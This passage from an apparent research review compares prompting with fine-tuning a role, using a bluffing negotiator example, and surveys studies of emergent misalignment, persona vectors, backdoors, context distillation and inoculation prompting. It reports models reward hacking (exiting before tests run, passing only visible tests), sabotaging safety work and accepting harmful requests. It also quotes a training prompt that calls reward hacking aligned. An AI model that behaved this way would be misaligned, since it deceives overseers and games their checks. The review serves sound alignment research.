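These results don't show the personas becoming more alike. Their average ratings moved further apart, by 70% on average across the four models, partly because extreme answers stretch the differences. The evidence that the model represents them less distinctly comes from the activations of a single model, Qwen3-235B, as it read 1,000 persona prompts. Costa and Vicente estimated how many independent directions the differences between personas occupied, with the formula

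PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If ten directions carry equal variation, PR is 10, and if one direction carries it all, PR is 1. At the model's final layer, PR was 10.5% lower after insecure code than in the original, and about 7 percentage points of that drop went beyond what secure code caused. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was only half a point. The preliminary measurements on smaller models found the opposite, with the personas spreading over more dimensions after fine-tuning. The claim that harmful training makes a model worse at keeping characters apart is therefore still weak.

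The questionnaire results are evidence against the simplest explanation, that training replaced the assistant with a villain. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to nearly everything. None of the trained models showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, and the trained GPT-4o made no mistakes when asked to look up numbers in a table.

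### Does good conduct spread too?

Most of the worry about RL concerns bad habits, since models that learn to cheat on coding tasks have gone on to sabotage safety work. Good habits might also spread from one kind of task to the rest of a model's behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote test conversations about health, law, business and other fields, and rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. These conversations made up 5% of its RL training. A comparison model had the same amount of training without them.

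The model with the extra 5% did better on 44 of 53 evaluations and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. In a stricter version, the extra conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On a set of impossible coding tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

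Most of these results show behaviour generalizing across topics, and they are weaker evidence about whether behaviour learned under one role prompt appears under another. They do show that the reward mattered. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they checked.

The model's good conduct also extended to cases where it was less useful, and it refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. More refusals can raise a safety score without improving judgement, but the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team compared only questions that both models had answered. SFT may have a similar effect. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that training a helpful-only model on answers that followed a set of ethical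 principles also improved its safety in categories left out of the training.

Developers also train whole characters on purpose, and their method can turn a prompted role into a fine-tuned one. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 personas, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones, into three small open models. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model answered questions in character with these statements in its system prompt, while the small model answered the same questions without them. Training then pushed the small model towards the in-character answers and away from its own. Finally, the researchers had the small model write 12,000 transcripts in which it described itself or talked to itself, and trained it on those.

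One test added an instruction to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Models that only had a prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the fine-tuned models tended to stay in character, as one would expect if the character had become their default. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the fine-tuned model had to continue it. A classifier that guessed the persona from the second reply scored between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1, so the original model's reply did little to displace the trained character. These scores are averages across all 11 personas, so they don't show whether the loving character is as durable as the malicious one.

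A prompt can suppress a trained default without removing it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt, and it then accepted all of them. With a system prompt that told it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none. If the firm's fine-tuned negotiator bluffs in safety notices, adding "be honest" to the prompt may help, but the firm shouldn't rely on it.

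It is less clear whether good training protects a model against later bad training. After Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their model on bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had been through no RL at all. Ordinary RL might therefore have given the same protection. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found no protection when the good examples came earlier, in pre-training. Models whose pre-training included more text about well-behaved AI behaved better at first, but became misaligned like the rest after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

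*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small amount of further fine-tuning on harmless data could reverse emergent misalignment, even when the data had nothing to do with ethics. The firm might therefore be able to train the bluffing out of its fine-tuned agent, whereas with the prompted agent it would only have to delete the prompt.

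## Why does training reach the default when prompting does not?

Training a role into a model changes weights that the model also uses when nobody has mentioned the role, while a prompt changes only the model's input. For example, a model trained to act as a negotiator for a firm's sales team uses the same weights to invent a rival bidder as it does to draft the firm's safety notices.

### What one training step changes

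Suppose the firm trains its agent on a transcript in which the seller, under the negotiator prompt, invents a rival bidder. The training software runs the model on the prompt and the buyer's message, and calculates the probability the model gives the seller's reply. It then calculates the gradient, which is a list of how much a tiny change in each weight would affect that probability. It adjusts each weight slightly to make the reply more probable, with larger adjustments to weights that have more effect. Repeating this over many examples is called gradient descent.

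Some weights affect the reply only because the negotiator prompt is in the context. They might pass on information from the word "negotiator". Other weights would affect the reply under any prompt, perhaps by making claims about other buyers more likely in any email about a sale. Training adjusts both kinds of weight, and the gradient calculation doesn't include their effects on other conversations.

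A toy model makes the consequence easier to see. It is only an illustration, with two numbers in place of billions of weights. It uses log-odds, which for a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)]. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and negative log-odds mean less than that. In the toy model, the log-odds of a bluff are

b + c with the negotiator prompt, and

b without it.

The number b applies in every context, and c applies only when the prompt is present. At the start, b = −4 and c = 0, so the model bluffs in 1.8% of its answers with or without the prompt.

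The firm now trains the model on bluffs, always with the prompt present. A small increase in b raises b + c as much as the same increase in c, so the gradient is the same for both. If p is the current chance of a bluff with the prompt, each step adds η(1 − p) to b and to c, where η is the step size. With η = 0.5, the first step adds 0.49 to each. The bluff rate with the prompt rises from 1.8% to 4.7%, and the rate without it rises to 2.9%, even though every training example contained the prompt.

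Suppose the firm stops training when the log-odds under the prompt reach +4, a bluffing rate of 98.2%. The sum b + c has then risen by 8. Since b and c moved in equal steps, each rose by 4, so b = 0 and c = 4. Without the prompt, the log-odds are now 0, and the model bluffs in 50% of its answers.

By comparison, a model with no extra training might already bluff 98.2% of the time when a prompt tells it to. In the toy model, this case has b = −4 and c = 8. Deleting the prompt removes the 8, so the rate returns to 1.8%.

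The 50% depends on the equal split, which is an assumption. If the steps for b are smaller than those for c, less of the change reaches the default:

| Share of the change that goes to b | b after training | Bluffs with the prompt | Bluffs without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| 25% | −2 | 98.2% | 11.9% |
| 10% | −3.2 | 98.2% | 3.9% |
| 0% | −4 | 98.2% | 1.8% |

The agent haggles identically in all four cases, so the firm can't find out which one it has by watching it at work.

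Reinforcement learning makes an update of the same form when the model happens to bluff and the bluff scores better than average, multiplied by how much better it scored. With ChatGPT's goblins, most of the change seems to have been in the shared part, since the rates with and without the Nerdy prompt grew by nearly the same proportion. When both rates are low, nearly equal proportional growth means a nearly equal rise in log-odds, which in the toy model is a change in b alone. Reused outputs may account for some of the rise.

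### What the training objective leaves out

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the software minimises a single quantity, the loss:

L(θ) = −average of log p(y | r, x; θ)

In this formula, θ is the model's weights, r the role prompt, x the buyer's message and y the reply in the transcript, and the average is over the training examples. If every example contains r, the loss doesn't depend on what the model does without r. In the toy model, b = 0 with c = 4 gives the same loss as b = −4 with c = 8, although the first model bluffs in half of its answers without r and the second hardly ever does.

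In the toy model, a penalty on distance from the starting weights would favour the model that bluffs everywhere over the one that keeps its default. Bluffing everywhere (b = 0, c = 4) requires moving both numbers by 4, a straight-line distance of about 5.7, while keeping the default (b = −4, c = 8) requires moving c by 8.

There is evidence from real models that general restraints on training do little to keep a behaviour narrow, though it concerns spread across topics. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on unsafe or sycophantic advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave the same kind of advice about others. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, the amount of data and other settings. Then they compared the rate on the trained subject with the rate on each other subject,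 using the formula

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. Like log-odds, it stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. For each pair of subjects, the results from all five models lay close to one straight line with slope β. The toy model also produces a straight line, since its log-odds without the prompt rise by half a unit for every unit with it.

Most training settings moved the models along the line without changing its slope. Models that gave less unsafe advice on other subjects had usually learned less of it on the trained subject too. In a Qwen model, the slope changed by at most 0.13 when the strength of weight decay (a standard technique that keeps weights small) was varied, or when training was switched to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues also used the lines to predict the results of a left-out model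 from the others, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 1 would be perfect.

Choosing which weights to train had a larger effect. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and some runs updated only three neighbouring layers. For the spread of unsafe advice from medicine to do-it-yourself projects, the slope was 0.63 when training changed the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed the last three. Late layers gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects, as expected if early layers do more of the processing that different subjects share. But sycophancy spread to other subjects nearly in full whichever layers were trained, so late-layer training might not confine a bluffing role to its prompt.

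The most direct protection is to add other contexts to the training data. If the firm includes ordinary conversations with honest answers and no negotiator prompt, those examples push b down while the bluffs push b + c up, so c has to increase to make up the difference. This may be why the GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues trained mostly on ordinary chat seldom misbehaved unless a prompt resembled its insecure-code examples. Even so, the ordinary chats did not prevent misbehavior in every other context.

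### Training examples as evidence about a character

Shared weights explain why training reaches the default, but not why a model that has learned to write insecure code starts to praise Nazis instead of just writing worse code. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues offers an explanation. Pre-training teaches a model to continue the words of many characters, so each training example also carries information about which character is speaking. They suggest asking what sort of character would give output y in response to input x. Training on that example should make the assistant more like that character, including in ways the example didn't mention.

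A strict version treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(example | liar) / P(example | honest assistant)

As a made-up example, suppose the original model assigns a 99% probability to the assistant being honest and 1% to it being a habitual liar. An honest assistant would invent a rival bidder in 1% of replies, and a habitual liar would do so in 50%. Training on one email about machinery that contains this bluff raises the probability of the liar from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. A habitual liar would also lie in safety notices, so training on the two emails makes the model more likely to lie there too.

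Text in a prompt can work as evidence in the same way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a Bayesian account in which examples in the context change the probability a model assigns to underlying concepts, such as a persona. More examples provide more evidence. If both accounts are right, a pasted transcript and a training transcript can favour the same lying persona. But the pasted transcript affects the model only while it is in the context, whereas training changes the persona's odds at the start of every later conversation.

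Some of the best support comes from results that are otherwise hard to explain. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic bird names then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. Bird names have nothing to do with the number of states, but a person who used those names would probably have lived when there were fewer states. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

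There is also evidence from inside the models. Many of a base model's activation patterns remain after post-training and seem to represent the same concepts. One study cited by Marks and colleagues found that under 1% of the patterns it examined were specific to the post-trained model. The Assistant Axis also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) claims further support from the finding that emotions in text are as detectable in base models' activations as in those of their post-trained versions. That finding fits the idea that post-training mostly reuses what is already there, but it is little evidence of how roles generalize.

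Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict Bayesian version is somewhat too strong. One reason is an experiment in which a user's message says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks. Heads means a harmless sum about dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

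The assistant isn't speaking when the model completes the user's unfinished text. Even so, post-training made the model more likely to write that the user's coin landed on the side that leads to the task the assistant prefers. One explanation Marks and colleagues consider is persona leakage, in which training on one character strengthens its traits in everything the model writes, perhaps including other characters. If that is common, a trained role could affect more than the default persona.

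The same behaviour can also have different causes inside the model, and how it generalizes may depend on the cause. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who knows about the Games and lies. Or it might switch, whenever the subject comes up, to an honest character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Training rewards the denials in both cases, but only the first gives much reason to expect the model to lie about other things. We can't use the persona selection model to predict how the behaviour will generalize unless we know which of these the model has learned.

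Another weakness is that the account explains some results more easily than it could have predicted them. Many people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught, not malicious. If training on such code had produced a friendly but incompetent assistant, the persona selection model could have explained that too. The bird-name result is less open to this objection, because few modern writers use archaic bird names. Predictions made before an experiment would test the account better than more explanations of old results.

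Critics also doubt that personas will explain enough as models change. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that "helpful" and "harmless" are real concepts that training can select, but calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour. Marks and colleagues partly agree, because reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without human examples. Much more post-training could therefore produce behaviour unlike any character in the training text. They had not found the persona selection model becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuition and are uncertain about the future. The model is still a reasonable way to guess what else training might teach when the role is one that people also play, such as the negotiator.

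### Persona vectors

If prompts and training both work by changing which character is speaking, they should change some of the same patterns inside the model. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space that corresponds to a trait, and adding the vector to the activations brings out that trait. According to Marks and colleagues, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found such vectors for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The "evil" vector could be broken down into smaller patterns for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which were also active on pre-training text about those subjects.

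A simple way to calculate a direction of this kind is to subtract one average from another:

v = average activations on answers with the trait − average activations on answers without it

Mukherjee and colleagues used a related method on a model they had fine-tuned to give unsafe advice. For each layer, they averaged the model's activations over unsafe answers to a set of medical questions and subtracted the average over safe answers to the same questions. When they added multiples of the resulting vector to the original model's activations, that model also gave unsafe advice, although its weights had not changed.

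With such a vector one can also measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model:

shift = (average activations after training − average activations before) · v / |v|

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A positive shift means the model has moved towards the trait. The firm could calculate a vector for deceit, run its agent on ordinary office tasks without the negotiator prompt, and compare it with the original model. A shift towards deceit would be a warning that the default had changed, perhaps before anyone noticed a lie in a safety notice.

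Shifts in these patterns tend to accompany changes in behaviour after fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a "toxic persona" pattern in GPT-4o that grew stronger in the misaligned copies. Researchers could increase or reduce the misaligned behaviour by strengthening or weakening the pattern. The pattern was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened an existing pattern instead of creating a new one.

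Chen and colleagues found that system prompts, examples in the context and training data can all move a model along the same persona vectors. A prompted villain and a fine-tuned villain may therefore be much alike internally while both are playing the role.

However, a vector doesn't capture everything training does. In the Qwen model, adding the vector for unsafe advice had the strongest effect in the middle layers and often had little effect in early ones. But when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only a few layers, updates to early layers produced the steepest slopes for unsafe advice. Training can therefore spread a behaviour from layers where adding the vector has little effect.

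### Do the two differ only in how long they last?

Prompting and training share some mechanisms, but they differ in more than how long their effects last. In controlled comparisons, a model fine-tuned on some material often handles new questions worse than a model given the same material in its context.

Lampinen and colleagues found that the gap was widest for the invented celebrities, but it also appeared in simpler tests. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash statements about made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The model did better with the statements in its context than after fine-tuning on them. The advantage of context was larger when the model had to combine two statements to reach a conclusion, and nearly disappeared when it had read only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest.

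Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training material in its context and write down what followed from it, then added those inferences to the training set. The model fine-tuned on this expanded set often matched or outperformed a model that had all the material in its context. Some of the flexibility of in-context learning therefore seems to come from being able to reason about text that is still in the context. The main experiments used one model and mostly nonsense words, so the size of in-context learning's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may not carry over to other models or to roles.

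*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* reports different results for artificial languages. It tested whether 18 open models rated grammatical strings as more probable than strings containing an error. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model was almost perfect. In-context learning was much more uneven. With up to 32 examples, the average scores of model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Performance also depended more on which symbols the language used, even when the grammar stayed the same.

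The study also compared which strings each method made probable. Strings that were probable after fine-tuning also tended to be probable after prompting, but the correlation stayed below 0.8 and tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Prompting and training seem to pick up similar patterns at first and then diverge as they learn the language better. Mosbach and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning generalized better to unfamiliar natural-language data. The newer study found the same on one such dataset but not on its artificial languages, so neither method generalizes better in every setting.

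These studies didn't involve roles, but they suggest that fine-tuning a model to act as a negotiator has different effects from prompting it to act as one in every conversation. The two negotiators could bluff at the same rate with familiar buyers and still behave differently when a buyer does something new.

### Is in-context learning a temporary form of training?

Some researchers have argued that a model does something like gradient descent while it reads its context. By 2023, several groups had shown that simplified networks could do this on small problems such as fitting a straight line. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result, that the effect of a context on a layer is equivalent to a particular change in the layer's weights.

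A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by a weight of 2. A buyer's message produces an input of 3, so the output is 6. Adding the negotiator prompt changes the input to 4.5 and the output to 9. A network with a weight of 3 and no prompt would also produce 9. In general, if W is the original weights, a the input without the prompt and δ the amount the prompt adds to it, the smallest weight change that has the same effect is

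ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

With the numbers above, ΔW = (2 × 1.5) × 3 / 3² = 1.

Suppose a second message produces an input of 1 without the prompt and 1.2 with it. The output with the prompt is 2.4, and matching that without the prompt takes a weight of 2.4, not 3. The equivalent weight change therefore differs between messages, and in a real model it differs between pieces of text. Dherin and colleagues conclude that in general no single fixed change can reproduce a context exactly. The change is also purely mathematical. The computer never makes or stores it, so no weight change remains when the prompt is deleted.

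Dherin and colleagues point out that the resemblance to gradient descent is partly a matter of algebra, because any series of additions to a set of weights can be written as gradient descent on some suitably chosen loss. The resemblance is therefore informative only if that loss is related to the task. In one simplified network with specially chosen weights, they showed that reading the examples was exactly equivalent to one step of ordinary training on them. In tests on fitting linear functions, the implied weight changes also pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning. These results are encouraging for the theory, but fitting a linear function is very different from taking on a negotiator's habits.

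A fixed weight change can still come close to the effect of at least some prompts, and that effect remains when the prompt is gone. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes weight edits designed to replace a short phrase that improves a model's answers. The unedited model solved 40.8% of new problems without the phrase and 59.0% with it. The edited model solved 59.1% without the phrase, and adding the phrase made no real difference. One small edit moved the model's activations in almost the same direction as the phrase did (cosine similarity 0.95, where 1 means identical directions).

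### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation deliberately trains the effect of a prompt into a model's default behavior. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a setup in which the same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher sees a prompt and the student doesn't, and training makes the student's answers more like the teacher's. The method dates from 2021, and operators use it to avoid the cost of sending a long prompt with every request. Maiya and colleagues used the same principle to give small models a character, with a larger model as the teacher.

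In earlier versions, the student learned from answers that the teacher had written. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, had the student write its own answers without the prompt and then compared its predictions with the teacher's at every word. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the quantity they minimise is

L(θ) = average of KL[ p_student(y | x; θ) ‖ p_teacher(y | c, x) ]

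where c is the prompt, which only the teacher sees, x is the question and y the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same.

Tests of the method used system prompts written to improve medical question answering and the detection of harmful content. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task and model | Original, no prompt | Original, with prompt | Earlier distillation, no prompt | New distillation, no prompt |
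|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Harmful content, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Harmful content, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Harmful content, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

In every row, the distilled models did better without the prompt than the original models did with it. Distillation therefore did more than copy the prompt's effect, perhaps because they also trained on many questions from the same task. These prompts were meant to help with one task, so the results don't show whether distilling a character would affect unrelated work. In related experiments on games and mathematics, Ye and colleagues also tested instruction-following, and scores fell by at most about two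 points.

If the firm distilled its negotiator prompt, the purpose of the training would be to change the default. In the toy model, the student never sees the prompt, so c is inactive and the whole change goes to b. Moving b from −4 to +4 gives a bluffing rate of 98.2% with no prompt. How far the bluffing would spread beyond messages from buyers is a separate question.

Distillation also shows what can happen to behaviour that the training objective leaves out. The loss covers only the student's answers without the prompt, so it does not control how the student answers if someone puts the prompt back. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 14 combinations of models and tasks. In 8 of them, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones, even though the student had already learned what the prompt contains.

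They then added a term to the loss that penalised differences between the student's answers with and without the prompt. With this term, the prompt overturned a smaller share of correct answers in 12 of the 14 cases, and the average reduction was 7.2 percentage points. The firm has the opposite problem, since it trains with the prompt and worries about what happens without it, but it could try a similar remedy. While training the negotiator, it could run the model on ordinary requests without the prompt and penalise any departure from the original model's answers. The loss would then differ between b = −4 and b = 0, at least on the kinds of requests the firm thought to include.

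## Can a training prompt keep a role from becoming the default?

Penalising changes outside the role takes extra data and computation. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards, takes less of both because it changes only the prompts. In many experiments, such requests have counterintuitively made the unwanted behaviour rarer after training.

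### Spanish and capital letters

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all written in Spanish and in capitals. Without a training prompt, the model carried both habits into general chat. A training prompt about Spanish can keep the Spanish out of general chat, though the capitals often remain. When the prompt instead told the model to always capitalise, it kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals. No training answer showed one habit without the other, so the model can't have copied either result from an example.

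The separation was imperfect. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 somewhat worse at learning to write in capitals. In a repeat with a small Qwen model, training with the Spanish instruction led to capitalised English in 35% of test answers under a plain assistant prompt, and in 75% when that prompt also asked for concise answers. Even in this simple case, the apparent effect of training depended on the test prompt.

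An instruction can also target part of a dataset. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers half in Spanish and half in French, and it then used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. A firm that trusts most of its sales transcripts could in principle add an instruction about bluffing to only the doubtful ones.

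### Which prompts prevent emergent misalignment?

Emergent misalignment is a harder test because the unwanted behaviour is much broader than anything in the training data. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 separately on insecure code, on answers that exploited flaws in how a task was scored, and on expressions of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each dataset made the model give some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training nearly eliminated those answers in all three cases.

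The models kept their narrow habits, though. Without the prompt, they still wrote insecure code and preferred odd music. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt described malice, not the habits themselves. If the firm trained its negotiator under a prompt about malice, it might avoid a generally hostile model but still get one that bluffs in safety notices.

To find out whether any unusual prompt would do, Tan and colleagues trained on the insecure code with four different ones.

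| System prompt during training | Did it reduce emergent misalignment? |
|---|---|
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Yes |
| The assistant's code often has a subtle error, but it is helpful and honest otherwise | Yes |
| The assistant writes code, and users often ask it for code | No |
| A meaningless marker | No |

The two prompts about code were nearly the same length and shared most of their wording, so mentioning the errors seems to explain their different effects. A similar pattern appeared with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on a behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code that always followed a particular marker, mixed with secure code that never did. A prompt stating that the assistant is evil only when it sees "an unusual token" greatly weakened the trigger, even though the prompt did not identify the marker. A prompt that only described the assistant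 as evil was much less effective.

Small changes in wording had effects that are hard to explain by meaning. Prompts containing "malicious" brought emergent misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil" reduced it much less. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers. A copy trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Adding a prompt about either loving or hating owls during training prevented the increase, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Mentioning owls seems to have mattered more than describing the preference accurately.

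### Why asking for a behaviour can keep it out

Tan and colleagues propose that an inoculation prompt works by making the training answers less surprising. If the prompt has already made a Spanish answer likely, training should do little to change the weights to make Spanish more likely. It should change them more for the capital letters, which the prompt didn't mention.

The toy model of the bluffing negotiator can show how this might work. As before, the log-odds of a bluff are b without the training prompt and b + c with it, and b starts at −4. Earlier, c started at 0, which would suit a prompt that names the job without mentioning bluffs. Suppose the firm's prompt instead tells the model to invent rival offers, so that c starts at 6. The log-odds with the prompt are then +2, so the model bluffs in 88.1% of its answers before any training.

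A common measure of surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to what it reads. The surprise of a bluff falls from 4.0 when its probability is 1.8% to 0.13 when its probability is 88.1%. The training updates also shrink. With the same step size as before, the first update adds 0.06 to each of b and c instead of 0.49.

The firm again stops training when the log-odds with the prompt reach +4. The sum b + c has to rise by only 2, from +2 to +4. Split equally, this moves b from −4 to −3 and c from 6 to 7. Without the prompt, the model now bluffs in 4.7% of its answers, compared with 50% when c started at 0. Other starting values give results in between:

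| Starting value of c | Bluffs with the prompt before training | b after training | Bluffs without the prompt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 11.9% | −1 | 26.9% |
| 4 | 50.0% | −2 | 11.9% |
| 6 | 88.1% | −3 | 4.7% |
| 8 | 98.2% | −4 | 1.8% |

In the last row, the prompt already produces all the bluffing the firm wants, so there is nothing left to train. In every row, the finished agent bluffs 98.2% of the time when given the prompt.

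Measurements during training fit this account. As Tan and colleagues trained a Qwen model under the Spanish instruction, the probability of a capitalised English answer to a neutral prompt quickly rose to nearly 1, while the probability of an ordinary lower-case Spanish answer soon stopped rising.

A two-stage experiment gives stronger evidence, because it changed what a prompt meant to the model without changing the prompt's wording. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that it speaks German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob". They then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." Afterwards it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same training made the model speak German as Bob too. The prompt kept German from spreading to Bob only if the model already associated Alice with German. The effect was weaker in a variant where Alice wrote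 in capitals, so a learned association doesn't always work as well as a plain instruction.

A rival explanation is that some of the apparent protection comes from testing the model without a prompt it had always seen in training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Riché and Warncke found that a fixed training prompt can make any trait depend on that prompt, including traits it doesn't describe. In the toy model, c would then take a larger share of each step, whatever its starting value. The two irrelevant prompts failed in the insecure-code test, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation, but both effects could occur together.

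### Choosing a prompt in advance

If less surprise means less spread, a developer should be able to pick a good inoculation prompt before training by trying several on the original model and keeping the one that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned small open models on data that taught a useful skill together with a bad habit. For each prompt, they compared how strongly it brought out the habit before training with how well training with it kept the model from learning the habit.

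| Useful skill | Bad habit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solving coding problems | Writing code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Harassing the other person | 0.69 |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Rating a review higher because it mentions the ambience | 0.90 |

These correlations include neutral and unrelated prompts, so they partly reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant ones. They are less useful for choosing between two relevant prompts. In the divisor task, for example, three prompts brought out a lot of agreement with wrong answers before training but were poor at preventing it when used during training. The method was better at ruling prompts out, since prompts that didn't raise agreement before training never helped during training.

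Wichers and colleagues also ran the coding task on a base model, Qwen 2 7B. Before fine-tuning, none of their prompts made the model write code that passed only the visible test. After fine-tuning entirely on such code, the models trained with inoculation prompts still cheated less than the model trained without one, and two of the four prompts led to better results than the original model's. This doesn't fit the first row of the toy table, which predicts no benefit when a prompt fails to elicit the behavior before training.

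One possible reason is that a prompt can make cheating much more likely but still too rare to show up in a sample of answers. Another is that the cheating became tied to the prompt, as Riché and Warncke would expect. Prompts unrelated to cheating did much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts does not by itself explain the result.

Wording also mattered in the divisor task, where "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. It would be sensible for the firm to train small test models with several wordings before relying on one.

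Inoculation prompts seem fairly safe to use on data that turn out to be harmless. When Wichers and colleagues added them to examples without the bad habit, the models learned the useful skills about as well as they did without the prompts. On the Reddit data, though, the models became worse at following instructions.

### Reward hacking during reinforcement learning

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training answers, so a prompt that asks for bad behaviour can also make the model try that behaviour more often. Riché and colleagues list this among the method's known drawbacks.

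The behaviour at issue is usually reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task. One example in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is a program that exits with a success code before any test can run. An inoculation prompt in the same paper asks the model to hack whenever it can, on the grounds that this helps developers find flaws in their tests, and calls reward hacking "helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

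*Countdown-Code* (2026) used a short hint about a loophole as an inoculation prompt for two small Qwen models during RL. Both models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time with the hint and almost never without it. This fits a model with a low b and a high c, although the test didn't include prompts similar to the hint.

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). Dubiński and colleagues describe its design. The models learned to reward hack in a production RL setting and reasoned in text before answering. The inoculation prompt was present both when the models wrote their answers and when training updated the weights on them. Each later test used its own ordinary system prompt. Inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the method to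 train its Claude models.

The same study also tested whether RL based on human feedback about chat-like conversations could repair models that had already learned to reward hack. Misalignment disappeared in chat tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. Preventing the spread during training therefore looks better than treating it later with chat data, though some misalignment remained after inoculation too.

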